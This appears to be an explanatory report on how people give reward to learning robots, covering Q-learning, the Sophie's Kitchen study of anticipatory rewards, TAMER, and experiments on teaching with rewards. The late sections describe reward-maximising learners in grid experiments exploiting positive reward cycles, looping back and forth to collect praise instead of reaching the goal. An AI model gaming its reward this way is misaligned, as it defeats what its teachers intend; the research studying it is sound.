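# How people use reward to tell a learning robot what to do next

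## What does a reward learner take a person's reward to mean?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a number, the reward, that goes up when things go well and down when they go badly. An engineer normally writes the rule that produces this number before training begins. Since the late 1990s, some researchers have instead had a person watch the robot or program and send the reward with a button, a slider or a spoken word. This could let people who cannot program teach a machine. In her MIT doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) argued that robots in everyday settings will need such teaching because nobody can give them in advance all the knowledge and skills they will use.

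A person (the teacher) sends rewards to a robot or program (the learner) through a button or slider (the reward channel). Standard algorithms treat a reward as an evaluation of something the learner has already done, but teachers do not always mean it that way. In Thomaz's experiment, most teachers at some point used reward to indicate what the learner should do next.

### States, actions and Q-values

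A household robot has to carry a dirty cup from the living-room table to the kitchen sink. Its *state* is what its sensors register about its situation, such as being at the table with an empty gripper, at the table holding the cup, or at the sink holding the cup. In each state it can choose among a few *actions*, such as picking something up, driving to the sink or putting something down. An action usually leads to a new state and may also bring a reward. In this example, the robot gets a reward of 1 when the cup lands in the sink and 0 at every other step.

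The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Finding a good policy is difficult because two of the three useful actions bring no immediate reward. Picking up the cup and picking up a magazine both give a reward of 0, but they differ in what can follow. The learner tracks this difference with a *Q-value*, its estimate of the total future reward that follows from taking a given action in a given state. To calculate the total, the learner multiplies each reward by a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step that separates it from the present, so early rewards count for more than late ones. With a discount factor of .75, the reward of 1 at the sink is worth .75 one step earlier and about .56 two steps earlier.

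Q-values start out uniform or random, and the learner corrects them as it goes. A widely known method for doing this is Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan described in 1992 and which Thomaz chose for her experiments because so many researchers understand it. After every action the learner computes:

Q[s,a] ← Q[s,a] + α(r + γ max Q[s′,a′] − Q[s,a])

Here s is the state the learner was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received, and s′ is the resulting state. The term max Q[s′,a′] is the highest Q-value among the actions available in s′, which is the learner's current estimate of how well it can do from there. The learner multiplies this by the discount factor γ and adds r to get a new estimate of the value of taking a in s. Subtracting the old estimate, Q[s,a], gives the error. The learner then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way toward the new one, where α is the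 learning rate. Thomaz used α = .3 and γ = .75, so each update closed 30 per cent of the gap between the two estimates.

Suppose all Q-values start at zero and the robot happens to take the three right actions in order, run after run. With Thomaz's settings the values develop like this:

| After run | Pick up the cup | Drive to the sink | Put the cup in the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | .30 |
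| 2 | 0 | .07 | .51 |
| 3 | .02 | .16 | .66 |
| very many | .56 | .75 | 1 |

The reward arrives at the last step, and its value spreads back toward the first by one step per run, so Q-learning handles late rewards well. Deciding which past actions a reward should count for is called *credit assignment*. Q-learning credits the reward r to a, the action that has just ended, and through a to the actions that led up to it, but not to any action the learner has yet to choose.

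### Before the action and after it

In their article *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, which shares its title with the thesis, Thomaz and Breazeal divide a standard learner's cycle into four steps: select an action, take it, sense the world and the reward, and update the policy. A person's signal could enter this cycle at either the update, where it changes the Q-value of what the robot has done, or action selection, where it changes what the robot does next.

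The effects act at very different speeds. If the robot picks up the magazine and the teacher punishes it, the lower Q-value makes no difference until the robot is empty-handed at the table again, which Thomaz and Breazeal point out can take a very long time. Steering action selection works immediately, but the Q-values don't change until the robot has carried out the action and updated them.

*Feedback* is a signal that judges an action the learner has already taken, and *guidance* is a signal about an action it has yet to take. Guidance may name the action, in which case it is *action advice*, or it may only draw attention to an object. Broekens's encyclopedia entry *Robot Learning from Feedback* places feedback "after the fact" and guidance "before the fact". In its example of a robot looking for food, smiling at the robot after it takes the correct turn is feedback, and proposing a turn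 before it chooses one is guidance.

Both ideas predate 2006. Thomaz's survey of earlier work includes a 1992 system by Clouse and Utgoff in which a person occasionally biased the learner's choice of actions, and others in which a person drove the robot by remote control while it learned. She lists these separately from systems in which a person supplied the reward, where reward was typically the teacher's only way to influence the learner.

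### Early systems with a person behind the reward

One of them, Cobot, was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a public text-based online community whose members talk and act out gestures by typing. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues reported in *Cobot* on five months of training, from May to October 2000. Every few minutes the program chose among nine actions, such as raising a topic of conversation, introducing two users to each other or staying silent. Any user could type a command to reward or punish it, and the program also counted a hug as weak praise and a spank as weak punishment. Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. When a user had clear preferences, it learned a policy that matched them.

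Cobot's learning algorithm credited any reward that came in before the next action to the current one, then passed some of the credit back to earlier actions. Since the actions came minutes apart, this window was long, and the algorithm could not treat a reward within it as being about the next action. Isbell and colleagues knew that some rewards were credited to the wrong action. Cobot also answered users who addressed it, outside the learning process, and people sometimes rewarded those answers. Isbell and colleagues regarded such rewards as noise. That is reasonable for errors unrelated to the action being credited, which tend to average out as data accumulate, but a regular habit of giving rewards for the next action would not average out in the same way.

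Cobot's average reward also fell over the five months, even though the program was learning. Isbell and colleagues attributed this to users who grew bored with its behaviour and to satisfied users who stopped sending any reward. Boredom and satisfaction don't affect a reward rule written by an engineer, so this was early evidence that a person's reward is a different kind of signal.

Other researchers borrowed from animal training. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a mobile robot that learned several distinct tasks from the same built-in behaviour through carefully timed reinforcement. In *Robotic clicker training*, Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002) adapted clicker training for AIBO, Sony's robot dog. In clicker training, the trainer marks each step toward the goal with a click and saves the treat for the finished behaviour. Kaplan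 and Oudeyer's patent on the robot version, *Training of autonomous robots* (2004), replaces the click with the spoken word "good" and the treat with a pat on the head or the word "Bravo". One way to teach the robot the link between the two signals was to present them in succession, preferably more than 30 times. When it heard "good", the robot tried behaviours similar to the one it had just shown, and when it heard "Bravo", it registered the behaviour that had earned the praise. To teach an unusual behaviour such as digging, the trainer could say "good" when the robot sat and again when it made its "hello" gesture.

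Kaplan and Oudeyer write that the trainer "guides" the robot with these words. In the terms used here, each "good" is still feedback, because it judges what the robot has just done. Its effect is unusually quick because it narrows what the robot tries next, and the robot doesn't have to return to the same state first. What a signal is about is therefore separate from where it acts on the learner, though the two are easy to confuse.

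Trainable characters in games and animation followed the same pattern. *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters* (Blumberg, 2002) combined reinforcement learning with ideas from animal training to let animated characters learn in real time. Thomaz also cites work by Stern and colleagues (1998) and Evans (2002) in which a person could send praise or punishment at any moment, whereas clicker trainers send only positive signals and follow a schedule.

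Thomaz and Cakmak, in *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots*, later placed the human-reward and clicker systems near the exploration end of a scale from pure exploration to pure guidance. The learner does most of the exploring, so the teacher does not have to pay attention all the time. The drawback, in their view, is that the teacher has very few ways to help and usually has to learn how to deal with the machine first.

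Thomaz identified two assumptions that designers made when they let a person supply the reward. They modelled the person's signal as indistinguishable from any other feedback from the environment, and they took it to concern only past actions. Cobot's falling reward was already evidence against the first assumption. In her thesis, she examined the second by asking whether people also use the reward channel to steer the next action. Broekens later concluded that human feedback "cannot simply be equated with reward", because people mix judgements of the past with signals about the future and attempts to direct attention.

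### Rewarding what has not happened

An *anticipatory reward* is a reward that the teacher gives for an action the learner has not taken yet, to guide it towards that action. The term is Thomaz's, and Broekens uses "anticipatory feedback". Such a reward is ambiguous because a button press between two actions could refer to either one, and the learner receives the same number in both cases.

The robot at the table has just knocked a magazine to the floor, and its gripper now hovers beside the cup. The teacher sends a reward of 1, meaning "yes, that one". If all Q-values start at zero, the update raises the value of knocking the magazine to the floor to .3 and leaves the value of picking up the cup at 0.

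Thomaz uses "anticipatory reward" for two different things. Some of her teachers, she writes, rewarded "actions the agent was about to do". Interviews also suggested that people were indicating what they wanted, or did not want, the learner to use next. In the first case the teacher approves of the *intended action*, the one the learner has chosen but not yet carried out. The reward is correct but early, and a learner that held it back for one step would credit it to the right action. In the second case the teacher has an action in mind that the learner may not have chosen. Suppose the gripper hovers beside a flower vase and the teacher, hoping to turn the robot toward the cup, sends the same reward of 1. Holding it back for one step would now reward picking up the vase. This kind of signal can help only during action selection, before the robot commits to an action, and it has to include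 some indication of what the teacher wants, which a number alone does not.

The first case also assumes that the teacher can tell what the robot is about to do. A teacher can see this from a hovering gripper, but a program that selects an action and carries it out in the same instant gives no sign of it beforehand, so the teacher's approval is based on a guess.

Animal trainers keep prompts and rewards separate, according to a patent by Kaplan and Oudeyer. They are roboticists arguing for their own method, so their account of animal training is second-hand. In luring, the trainer holds a toy or treat in front of the dog's nose to draw it into position. In capturing, the trainer waits until the dog does the right thing by itself and then rewards it. The same piece of food could be a prompt or a reward, depending on whether the trainer holds it out before the movement or gives it afterwards.

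The click belongs with the reward because it marks a movement the animal has just made. A marker might help partly by offsetting the effect of delay. *How clicker training works* (Feng, 2016) reviews laboratory findings that animals learn a new behaviour more slowly when its consequences come late, and that a signal predicting those consequences during the wait can reduce this slowing.

Trainers add the command word only once the animal has learned the behaviour, and they say it just before or just after the animal performs it. Many dog owners instead start with the word, repeating "sit" while pushing the dog's hindquarters down. Kaplan and Oudeyer give several reasons why this works badly. One is that the owner very often says the word while the dog is still standing, so the dog cannot connect it with sitting.

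## How do we know that people reward actions that have not happened yet?

The main evidence comes from Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which people trained a simulated robot to bake a cake. Thomaz developed it at the MIT Media Lab with Breazeal and Guy Hoffman, and 18 people played the first version. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, gives the fullest account of the results. Thomaz's 2006 thesis adds the exact instructions and procedure, which matter for judging what the players meant.

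### The cake task

The robot, Sophie, stands in the middle of a kitchen with a shelf, a table and an oven around it. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray all start on the shelf. Sophie can turn left or right to face another place, pick up an object there, put down the object it holds, or use that object on another one. It can hold only one object at a time.

To bake the cake, Sophie has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. One working sequence that Thomaz lists takes 28 actions, because Sophie has to fetch each object from the shelf separately. The game has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some wrong moves, such as putting the eggs in the oven, count as disasters. After a disaster, Sophie receives a reward of −1 and the kitchen resets for a new round. The kitchen also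 resets when the cake is done.

Sophie used Q-learning, with the update rule and settings described in the previous section. It chose at random among the actions with the highest Q-values, so early in training it acted mostly at random. The player's job was to shorten this search by sending rewards.

### What the players could send

When a player pressed the mouse button on the kitchen scene, a box appeared. Dragging the mouse up made the box greener and the reward more positive, and dragging it down made the box redder and the reward more negative. Releasing the button sent the reward, a number between −1 and 1. Players could send a reward at any time, and Sophie kept going whether or not they did. The program paused briefly after each action to give players time to respond. If a player sent several rewards during one cycle, the learner received only the last one.

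Players could also attach a reward to an object by clicking on it, and the object lit up to show it was the target. Thomaz and colleagues call these object rewards. In the written instructions, such a click meant "Hey Sophie, this is what I'm talking about". A click anywhere else sent a general reward, which applied to "everything in general".

The choice of object had no effect on Sophie's learning, because the algorithm used only the number. The players didn't know this. Thomaz had added the option to test a different idea, that people would rather comment on one part of a situation than on all of it.

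The instructions told players that they could not tell Sophie what to do or perform any actions themselves, and could only give feedback with the mouse. Players trained Sophie for as long as they liked, and then the experimenter tested whether it could bake the cake alone. Payment started at $5 and rose with Sophie's performance, so players had a reason to teach well.

Thomaz and colleagues recruited people from the campus by email. Players rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7 (standard deviation 2.3), so the group was more expert than the public but varied widely. Only one of the 18 failed to teach Sophie the task. A software error cut four sessions short on the first day. The researchers left those four players out of some analyses but kept them in the counts of how people used rewards, because those players had already spent a good deal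 of time training.

### Two counts from the log

The program logged every action and every reward, along with the object the player had clicked, so Thomaz and colleagues could check what each reward was about. If players meant object rewards as feedback, they should have clicked on the object Sophie had just used. For example, if Sophie has just put flour in the bowl, feedback should go to the flour or the bowl. A click on the eggs, which are still on the shelf, looks more like a suggestion.

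Eight of the 18 players gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the last object Sophie had used. Many clicks therefore did not fit the standard interpretation, but this count does not show what those players meant instead.

Thomaz and colleagues therefore looked for a situation in which only guidance would make sense. They chose moments when Sophie is facing the shelf and the bowl or tray on it is empty. An empty bowl on the shelf is not progress, because the bowl starts out that way and Sophie has to move and fill it to bake the cake. So a player who clicks on it and sends a positive reward is probably telling her to pick it up, not praising something she has done with it.

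Of the 18 players, 15 gave rewards to an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. For well over half of the players, Thomaz and colleagues describe these as a substantial percentage of all the rewards the player gave to the bowl or tray. They concluded that people were using rewards to direct Sophie to particular objects, as well as to judge what it had done.

### What players said afterwards

After the game, an experimenter informally asked each player for their thoughts on the experience, without set questions. Many players said they had used object rewards to show Sophie which object to use next or which to leave alone. Some said they had tried this but it "didn't seem to work". Others said they had not understood what an object reward meant to Sophie. Thomaz and colleagues do not report how many players gave each answer.

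The interviews support the guidance interpretation because people described the habit without being asked about it. However, the players had first filled in a questionnaire that may have made them more likely to talk about directing the robot. It asked them to rate statements such as "The robot character understood where I was trying to direct it", and another statement referred to the player's "commands". The questionnaire cannot have influenced the clicks, because the players had already finished training.

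### Other ways to read the clicks

The rules of the game allow a few other interpretations of a positive reward to the empty bowl or tray, so Thomaz and colleagues' claim that it "could only be interpreted as guidance" is too strong. The hypothetical examples below show how the two counts would treat different clicks.

| What Sophie has just done | Object the player rewards | How the counts treat it | What the player may mean |
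|---|---|---|---|
| Started a new round, facing the shelf | Empty bowl | Guidance | "Take the bowl" |
| Picked up the flour | Flour | Feedback | "Well done", or "now use it" |
| Picked up the tray too early and put it back | Empty tray | Feedback by the last-object count, guidance by the bowl-and-tray test | "Right, leave that for later" |
| Finished the cake, after which the kitchen reset | Empty tray | Guidance by the bowl-and-tray test | "Well done", a moment too late |

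The bowl-and-tray test could therefore overcount guidance. The last two rows of the table describe feedback that would look like guidance in the log. Practice clicks could look like guidance too, because the instructions invited players to try out the mouse before they pressed Start, when the bowl and tray were both empty. If the log included that practice, some of the clicks were not meant as feedback.

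The tray is also weaker evidence than the bowl. Thomaz argues that an empty bowl or tray on the shelf belongs to no good sequence of actions, except at the very start. But in the 28-step sequence she lists, the tray stays on the shelf until step 20, and Sophie returns to the shelf four times before picking it up. A player who was pleased with Sophie at any of those moments could click carelessly.

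These alternatives probably explain some clicks but are unlikely to explain most of them. Finished cakes and corrected mistakes happen only occasionally, while well over half of the players sent a substantial percentage of their bowl and tray rewards in this situation. The interviews are also consistent with the clicks, so it is reasonable to conclude that many of these players used object rewards as guidance.

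Late feedback is a more general problem, since a player who reacts slowly may click on an object after Sophie has moved on to another. But in Thomaz's 28-step sequence, the object Sophie handles changes only six times, so a reward given one action late would usually still be for the right object. The object may have changed more often during the early wandering, so late clicks could account for part of the first count.

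The first count could also miss guidance. In the second row of the table, a player who clicks on the flour in Sophie's hand may want Sophie to put it in the bowl, but the log would record this as a reward about the last object used, which counts as ordinary feedback.

### Did the game invite people to point?

Clicking on an object is very close to pointing at it, which people ordinarily do to draw attention to something. Pointing doesn't specify whether the person means a past action or a future one. Players who could not give commands could only give rewards, and part of giving a reward looked like a way to indicate objects.

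Thomaz writes that the instructions "clearly stated" that the messages were feedback. The instructions used the word "feedback", but did not specify that a reward had to come after an action. Later versions of the game included a sentence explaining that players could send feedback messages "after Sophie does an action". The first 18 players did not have that sentence, and some may have understood "feedback" to include any helpful signal.

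The later versions also dropped object rewards. Some players had a separate guidance click instead, and the others could send only general rewards. Thomaz's follow-up studies involved about 200 people, but these versions could not repeat the original count, so the figures of 8 and 15 players still come from a single group of 18.

The greater limitation is that both counts cover only object rewards, which some players used often and others rarely. The remaining rewards were general and had no recorded target, so it is impossible to tell from the log whether a player was praising the last action or urging the next one. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of how often people send anticipatory rewards with a plain button or slider, which is all that most systems that learn from human reward offer.

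Even for object rewards, Thomaz and colleagues mainly reported how many people gave guidance. They did not publish the share of all rewards that players meant as guidance, and the harm to the robot's learning depends on that share. A learner might hardly be affected if one reward in a hundred is guidance, but if one in three is, a large part of its training data would link rewards to the wrong actions.

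### Why players used object rewards less over time

Many players tried object rewards in the first quarter of their session and had largely stopped by the last quarter. In the interviews, many said these rewards "did not seem to be working". They were right, because an object reward had the same effect as a general one.

This fits the guidance interpretation well. A player who clicks on the bowl to make Sophie pick it up expects to see a result at the next action, so the failure is obvious if Sophie picks up the spoon instead. A player who meant the click as a judgement of the past would have less reason to expect an immediate change.

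The decline also suggests that people give up this kind of guidance when it fails, which might make the problem smaller over a long training session. But we can't confirm this from the log, because a player who stopped clicking on objects might have continued to guide with general rewards.

While object rewards declined, the total number of rewards went up. Players averaged .77 rewards per action over the whole session, and this ratio rose over the first three quarters. Thomaz had expected it to fall, because Cobot's users had lost interest over time. She attributes the rise to players realizing that their rewards were helping. By the third quarter, many players' ratios were approaching or exceeding 1. A ratio above 1 means that the player sometimes sent more than one reward per action. The extra rewards could have been hints about the next action, but they could equally have been repeated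 praise, and Thomaz did not analyse them separately.

### Rewarding what the robot will do, or what it should do

The rewards in the bowl-and-tray test do not quite fit Thomaz's description of them as rewards for what Sophie was about to do. In this first version of the game, Sophie gave no sign of which object it would choose next. A player who clicked on the empty bowl could see that Sophie was facing the shelf, but not that it had chosen the bowl. In a later version, Thomaz added a gaze toward the objects to make Sophie's choices easier to predict.

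The experiment is therefore evidence that people reward what they want the learner to do. It provides little evidence about whether people approve or disapprove of an action they can see the learner intends to take.

### Informal reports from a plain reward interface

The closest thing to evidence that people reward intended actions is an observation in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2012). The researchers were working with TAMER, a method in which the learner models the trainer's rewards and chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. During informal testing, they noticed that people they had instructed to give feedback sometimes gave it for actions that had not yet occurred. They cite Thomaz's work as an earlier observation of the same tendency.

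The observation is useful because it does not depend on clicking objects. The basic TAMER interface for the robot that Knox and colleagues trained had two buttons, one for positive feedback and one for negative. If the informal tests used a similar interface, people also send early rewards when they have no way to point at an object.

Knox and colleagues don't report the number of trainers, the number of early rewards or how they identified those rewards. Their report also isn't fully independent of Thomaz's, because Breazeal co-authored both papers and Knox and colleagues already knew about Thomaz's finding when they described their own. An experimenter who expects early rewards may mistake a slow reaction to the previous action for an early reward.

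They suggest that trainers infer what the robot intends and respond to that. They ask readers to imagine their own voice as a child walks toward a dangerous street or a dog inches toward a steak. The voice would turn sharply negative, although neither the child nor the dog has done anything wrong yet. The example is persuasive as a description of everyday life, but it is a thought experiment about warnings, whereas the rewards to Sophie's empty bowl were meant to prompt an action. Nobody has established that the same people do both, or that people do both to the same extent.

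Knox and colleagues then modified TAMER so that the robot announced its next action and trainers could respond to the announcement. They planned to compare training with and without this addition, but had not yet done so when the paper appeared.

### When people speak to a learner

Speech is also useful for studying timing, because people tend to talk continuously and recordings show exactly when they say each word. For *How people talk when teaching a robot* (2009), Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues had people talk to a robotic dinosaur in unscripted, one-on-one sessions while it selected toy buildings to knock down. They found that people do not wait for the robot to finish an action before they speak.

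Kim and colleagues also found that people changed what they said depending on how well the robot had done before and spontaneously spoke with strong emotion. The researchers concluded that standard machine learning models may need changes to fit these habits.

This support comes from a different group, using a physical robot and a different task. It shows that a learner cannot safely assume that a signal arrives after the action it concerns. But a person can speak before an action is complete without speaking before it begins. For example, someone who shouts "no!" as the dinosaur leans toward the wrong building is judging an action already under way. If the learner has already registered that action as the current one, it could credit the signal correctly. The shout would be anticipatory only if it came while the robot was still choosing.

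People use speech, like a reward button, both to advise and to evaluate. A person who says "the red one" before the robot moves is clearly giving advice, not a reward. The problem described in this report arises when the person says "good" or "yes" at that moment, or when a system converts the tone of the words into a positive number. Early speech therefore shows that people want to communicate before the robot acts, but not how much of what they say a learner would treat as reward.

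Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, recorded one person playing three Atari games for ten minutes each. The player could say only "yes" and "no", and knew that a program would learn from both the key presses and the voice. When the researchers played back the recordings, they observed that the player used the words both to react to recent events and as "anticipatory guidance for future events". They therefore included an extra half second before and after each utterance when matching it to game events.

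This resembles anticipatory reward more than open conversation does, because "yes" and "no" are easy to convert into positive and negative numbers. It is still weak evidence, because the study had one speaker and the researchers did not count how many utterances were anticipatory. The speaker was also controlling the character. A player who says "yes" while steering toward a target knows what will happen next, whereas a teacher watching a learner can only hope or guess.

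In another experiment in the same paper, 14 teachers said "yes" or "no" to a simulated robot that had to pick up a nut on a grid and take it to a squirrel while avoiding bombs. Each teacher believed a program was listening, but a second participant who didn't know the task was steering the robot in response to the teacher's voice. The teachers said "yes" significantly more often than "no", which matches the positive bias among Sophie's players.

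Knierim and colleagues then tested whether teachers spoke more loudly or with a different pitch when the robot's move was especially good or bad. They found a significant link with loudness for only three of the 14 teachers, and for one person it ran in the opposite direction. They found no significant link across the whole group. If some of the words were about the next move, matching them with the current move would have weakened any real link. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and having few words per teacher could also produce a weak result.

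### Why timing alone cannot settle it

No study published up to October 2026 appears to have measured directly how often people use a plain reward button or slider to reward the next action. Such a study would need to establish both when each reward arrived and which action the teacher meant. The bowl-and-tray test gives some information about the intended action, and Kim's study gives information about timing, but neither gives both for ordinary rewards.

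Timing alone may not show which action a reward is for, because people take time to react. Knox and colleagues treat human reward as arriving after a varying delay. A reward that arrives just before Sophie picks up the flour could be an early reward for picking it up or a late reward for turning to the shelf, and the two can look identical in a log of reward times and values.

In many tasks, it is also hard to tell whether a person is rewarding the last action or the next one. Suppose the robot on the grid is three squares from the nut and heading straight for it. A "yes" may mean that the last step was good or that the robot should take another step in the same direction. The rewarded action is the same either way. It differs only when the right next action differs from the last one, for instance when the robot has to turn to avoid a bomb.

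Some studies cannot show whether people reward actions in advance, because they collect feedback only after each action. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people recruited online watched a virtual dog move from one tile to another and then rated each move on a slider. The researchers therefore knew which action each rating followed, and could show that people judged the same action differently depending on how the dog had behaved before.

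In the grid experiment by Knierim and colleagues, people could speak at any time. The system recorded the teacher's voice, the robot's position and the steering participant's key presses in 1.25-second steps. If network delays were accounted for, these recordings could show whether a "yes" tended to come before or after a change of direction, but the published analysis concentrated on loudness, pitch and other qualities of the voice.

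## Why would a teacher reward something that has not happened?

There are three main explanations, and a single early reward could fit all of them. Teachers may be reacting to what they think the learner intends to do. They may use reward to tell the learner what the right behaviour is, which can make sense at any moment, not only after the learner has earned a reward. Or they may want to give an instruction but have only a reward button. The first and third explanations rest mostly on informal observation and on what players of Sophie's Kitchen said afterwards. Psychologists have tested the second in experiments with more than 700 people, but every reward in those experiments came after the learner had moved, so they don't explain why teachers give rewards early.

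### Reacting to what the learner seems to intend

People may judge what a robot is about to do as if it had already done it, as Knox and colleagues suggested with their example of a child near a dangerous street. The early reward is then an ordinary judgement, sent sooner than the learner expects. Teachers also have a practical reason not to wait. When the robot that Knox and colleagues trained chose a bad move, it lost considerable time getting back to where it had been.

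This explanation assumes that people read intentions easily, and developmental psychology supports the assumption. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments in which nine-month-old infants watched a figure head for a goal and then expected it to adapt its movements when its surroundings changed. It also reviews an experiment in which 18-month-olds watched someone try and fail to do something, then imitated what the person had been trying to do, although they had never seen it done successfully.

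If teachers are reacting to intentions, we would expect them to give few early rewards to a learner that gives no sign of its next action. When the learner does give signs, the early reward should respond to the action they point to, and be negative if that action is wrong. The rewards for Sophie's empty bowl are hard to explain this way, because Sophie had given no sign of choosing it.

### Payment or message

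A Q-learner treats reward as something to collect. A child who learned this way would use the toilet to get stickers. Parents may instead expect the child to take the sticker as a sign that using the toilet is the right thing to do. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, ran two experiments to find out which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, reported those two experiments again and added five more, for a total of 737 participants.

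They modelled both kinds of learner. The *reward-maximising* learner puts the teacher's signal in the place of an ordinary reward and looks for the behaviour that brings the largest total over time. The *action-signalling* learner does not try to collect anything. It assumes that the teacher has a target policy in mind and treats each reward or punishment as evidence about that policy, using Bayes' rule:

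P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Here π* is a possible target policy and h is everything that has happened so far. P(π*) is how likely the learner thought that policy was at the start. Each further term is the probability that a teacher with this policy in mind would have sent signal f after the learner took action a in state s.

Suppose a dog is considering only two policies, "keep to the path" and "cut across the garden", and thinks them equally likely. It assumes its owner praises nine in ten correct steps and one in ten wrong steps. The dog takes a step along the path and hears "good dog". The probability of "keep to the path" rises from .5 to .9, and a second praised step on the path raises it to about .99. After that, the dog learns almost nothing from more praise, so it has no reason to go back and earn it again.

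If an owner praises every step towards the house and punishes wrong steps only mildly, a reward-maximising dog may get more reward by circling than by going inside. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle, which is a sequence of actions that returns the learner to its starting point with a net gain. Teachers who think of reward as an incentive should avoid creating these cycles, or remove them when a learner starts to exploit them, but the cycles are harmless for teachers who think of reward as a message.

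### Training a dog to stay off the garden

In the experiments, a virtual dog had to get from the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid to a house in the top right. The correct route was a four-step path up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles were garden. After each step, participants responded on a slider that ran from an electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to "a few delicious treats". Ho and colleagues coded these responses from −1 to 1.

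In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online each judged 24 moves by 24 different dogs, which covered every possible step on the grid. Ho and colleagues then calculated the total reward one dog would have received for walking up the path, turning back through the garden and returning to the start. This total averaged 1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 participants, although two of the steps were into or within the garden.

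The circuit would not have been tempting if participants thought a scolding hurts a dog more than praise pleases it, so Ho and colleagues asked them what dogs prefer. Of the 39 participants, 35 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all.

The slider also mixed signals that look like physical rewards, such as treats, with signals that look like messages, such as praise. In a further experiment with 80 people, half used a slider with only physical consequences (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half used one with only words. The difference hardly mattered, as 36 of 40 people in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group produced at least one loop.

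Not everyone used reward as the action-signalling model assumes. Ho and colleagues grouped participants in the first experiment by their responses. Fifteen had rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, while 16 had rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. Neither model predicted this second pattern, which Ho and colleagues call state training. They suggest that these teachers may have been teaching a simpler rule first, such as "stay on the path". If so, the teachers were using reward to show the dog where it should be from then on, rather than to mark its last step as correct.

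Teaching through separate moves by separate dogs is odd, so two more experiments used one dog that appeared to improve over several days. Its moves were fixed in advance, but all the participants in the first of these believed it was responding to them at least somewhat. After two days of perfect performance, the dog walked the loop on the last day. The 37 teachers gave it an average net reward of .67, and 24 gave a positive total. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. The average total was then .19, which Ho and colleagues could not distinguish from zero, although teachers were still rewarding the correct steps.

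This decline is weaker evidence than the first result against the idea that teachers give rewards in return for good behavior, because a trainer who uses treats that way might also phase them out. The decline also fits the idea that rewards are messages to the learner, since a teacher has less reason to repeat what the learner already knows.

The same experiments offer some indirect evidence that teachers react to intentions. Participants rated the dog's ability at the end of each day, and their ratings closely followed how often Ho and colleagues had set it to make the right move (an average correlation of .95 in the shorter experiment). People watching a learner can therefore form a good idea of what it tends to do, which they would need to guess its next move.

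### When the learner exploits the loop

Loops alone do not prove that teachers mean rewards as messages. A teacher who means them as incentives for good behaviour might not foresee that a dog could gain reward from a six-step detour. *Social is special* itself argues that setting rewards without loops takes considerable planning and becomes harder as the task grows. A better test is whether teachers change their rewards when they see a learner exploit a loop.

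Ho and colleagues ran this test three times, with 180 new participants each time. Each participant trained one of six learners for ten days of up to ten steps each. Two of the learners were action-signalling and four were reward-maximising, including versions of Q-learning and versions that knew the layout of the grid and used it to plan routes. The dogs occasionally took a random step in the first experiment but never in the second. In the third, a four-year-old boy called Alex replaced the dog and had to reach the bathroom without tracking mud over a white carpet.

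Participants taught the action-signalling learners the whole task. They also taught the reward-maximising learners to stay on the path, but many of them went back and forth in a loop, collecting praise, and did not go into the house. The planning learners were generally harder to teach than the Q-learners because they were better at finding these loops. Participants reduced their rewards for intermediate steps no more for reward-maximising learners than for action-signalling ones. In the first of these experiments, they gave the planning learners slightly more reward than the Q-learners.

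The task was not too difficult for the reward-maximising learners. Ho and colleagues also ran simulated teachers. Some of these rewarded only entering the house by the path and punished steps backward or into the garden, and they succeeded with all six learners in the time available. The human teachers failed because of the pattern of their rewards, and most did not change that pattern.

Some teachers may be able to adapt. *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, Ho's thesis containing earlier versions of these experiments, describes teachers who noticed that the dog was trying to get more rewards and deliberately lowered them. These dogs never took a random step, which made their behaviour easier to interpret. But Ho analysed only teachers whose dog had completed at least one perfect day. A reward-maximising dog is more likely to complete a perfect day if the loop stops earning it rewards,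 so this selection favours teachers who had lowered their rewards. The published experiment with non-exploring dogs compared all the teachers and found no such change.

Experience with real animals doesn't clearly help either. In the first experiment, according to the thesis, dog owners and parents were about as likely as anyone else to create loops. In the longer experiment with an improving dog, people who had trained dogs reduced their rewards more than others did. But in the shorter version, dog owners gave more reward for walking the loop. The groups were small and Ho made many comparisons, so these differences could be due to chance.

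Some evidence also comes from punishment. *Punishment* reports that people expected a punishment that communicated something, but cost the offender nothing, to work as well as one that imposed a cost. People sometimes even preferred the costless kind.

These results make it unlikely that most people plan their rewards as incentives for a learner that tries to collect them. It is less clear what teachers mean by their rewards, since about as many meant "stay on the path" as "that step was right". The evidence is also limited because all the participants knew they were training cartoon figures on a small grid.

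### A message can still come after the action

A teacher who treats reward as a message may still use it only to comment on past actions. In all seven experiments, the participant responded after the dog or child moved, so the experiments could not show whether people would reward a step that had not happened yet.

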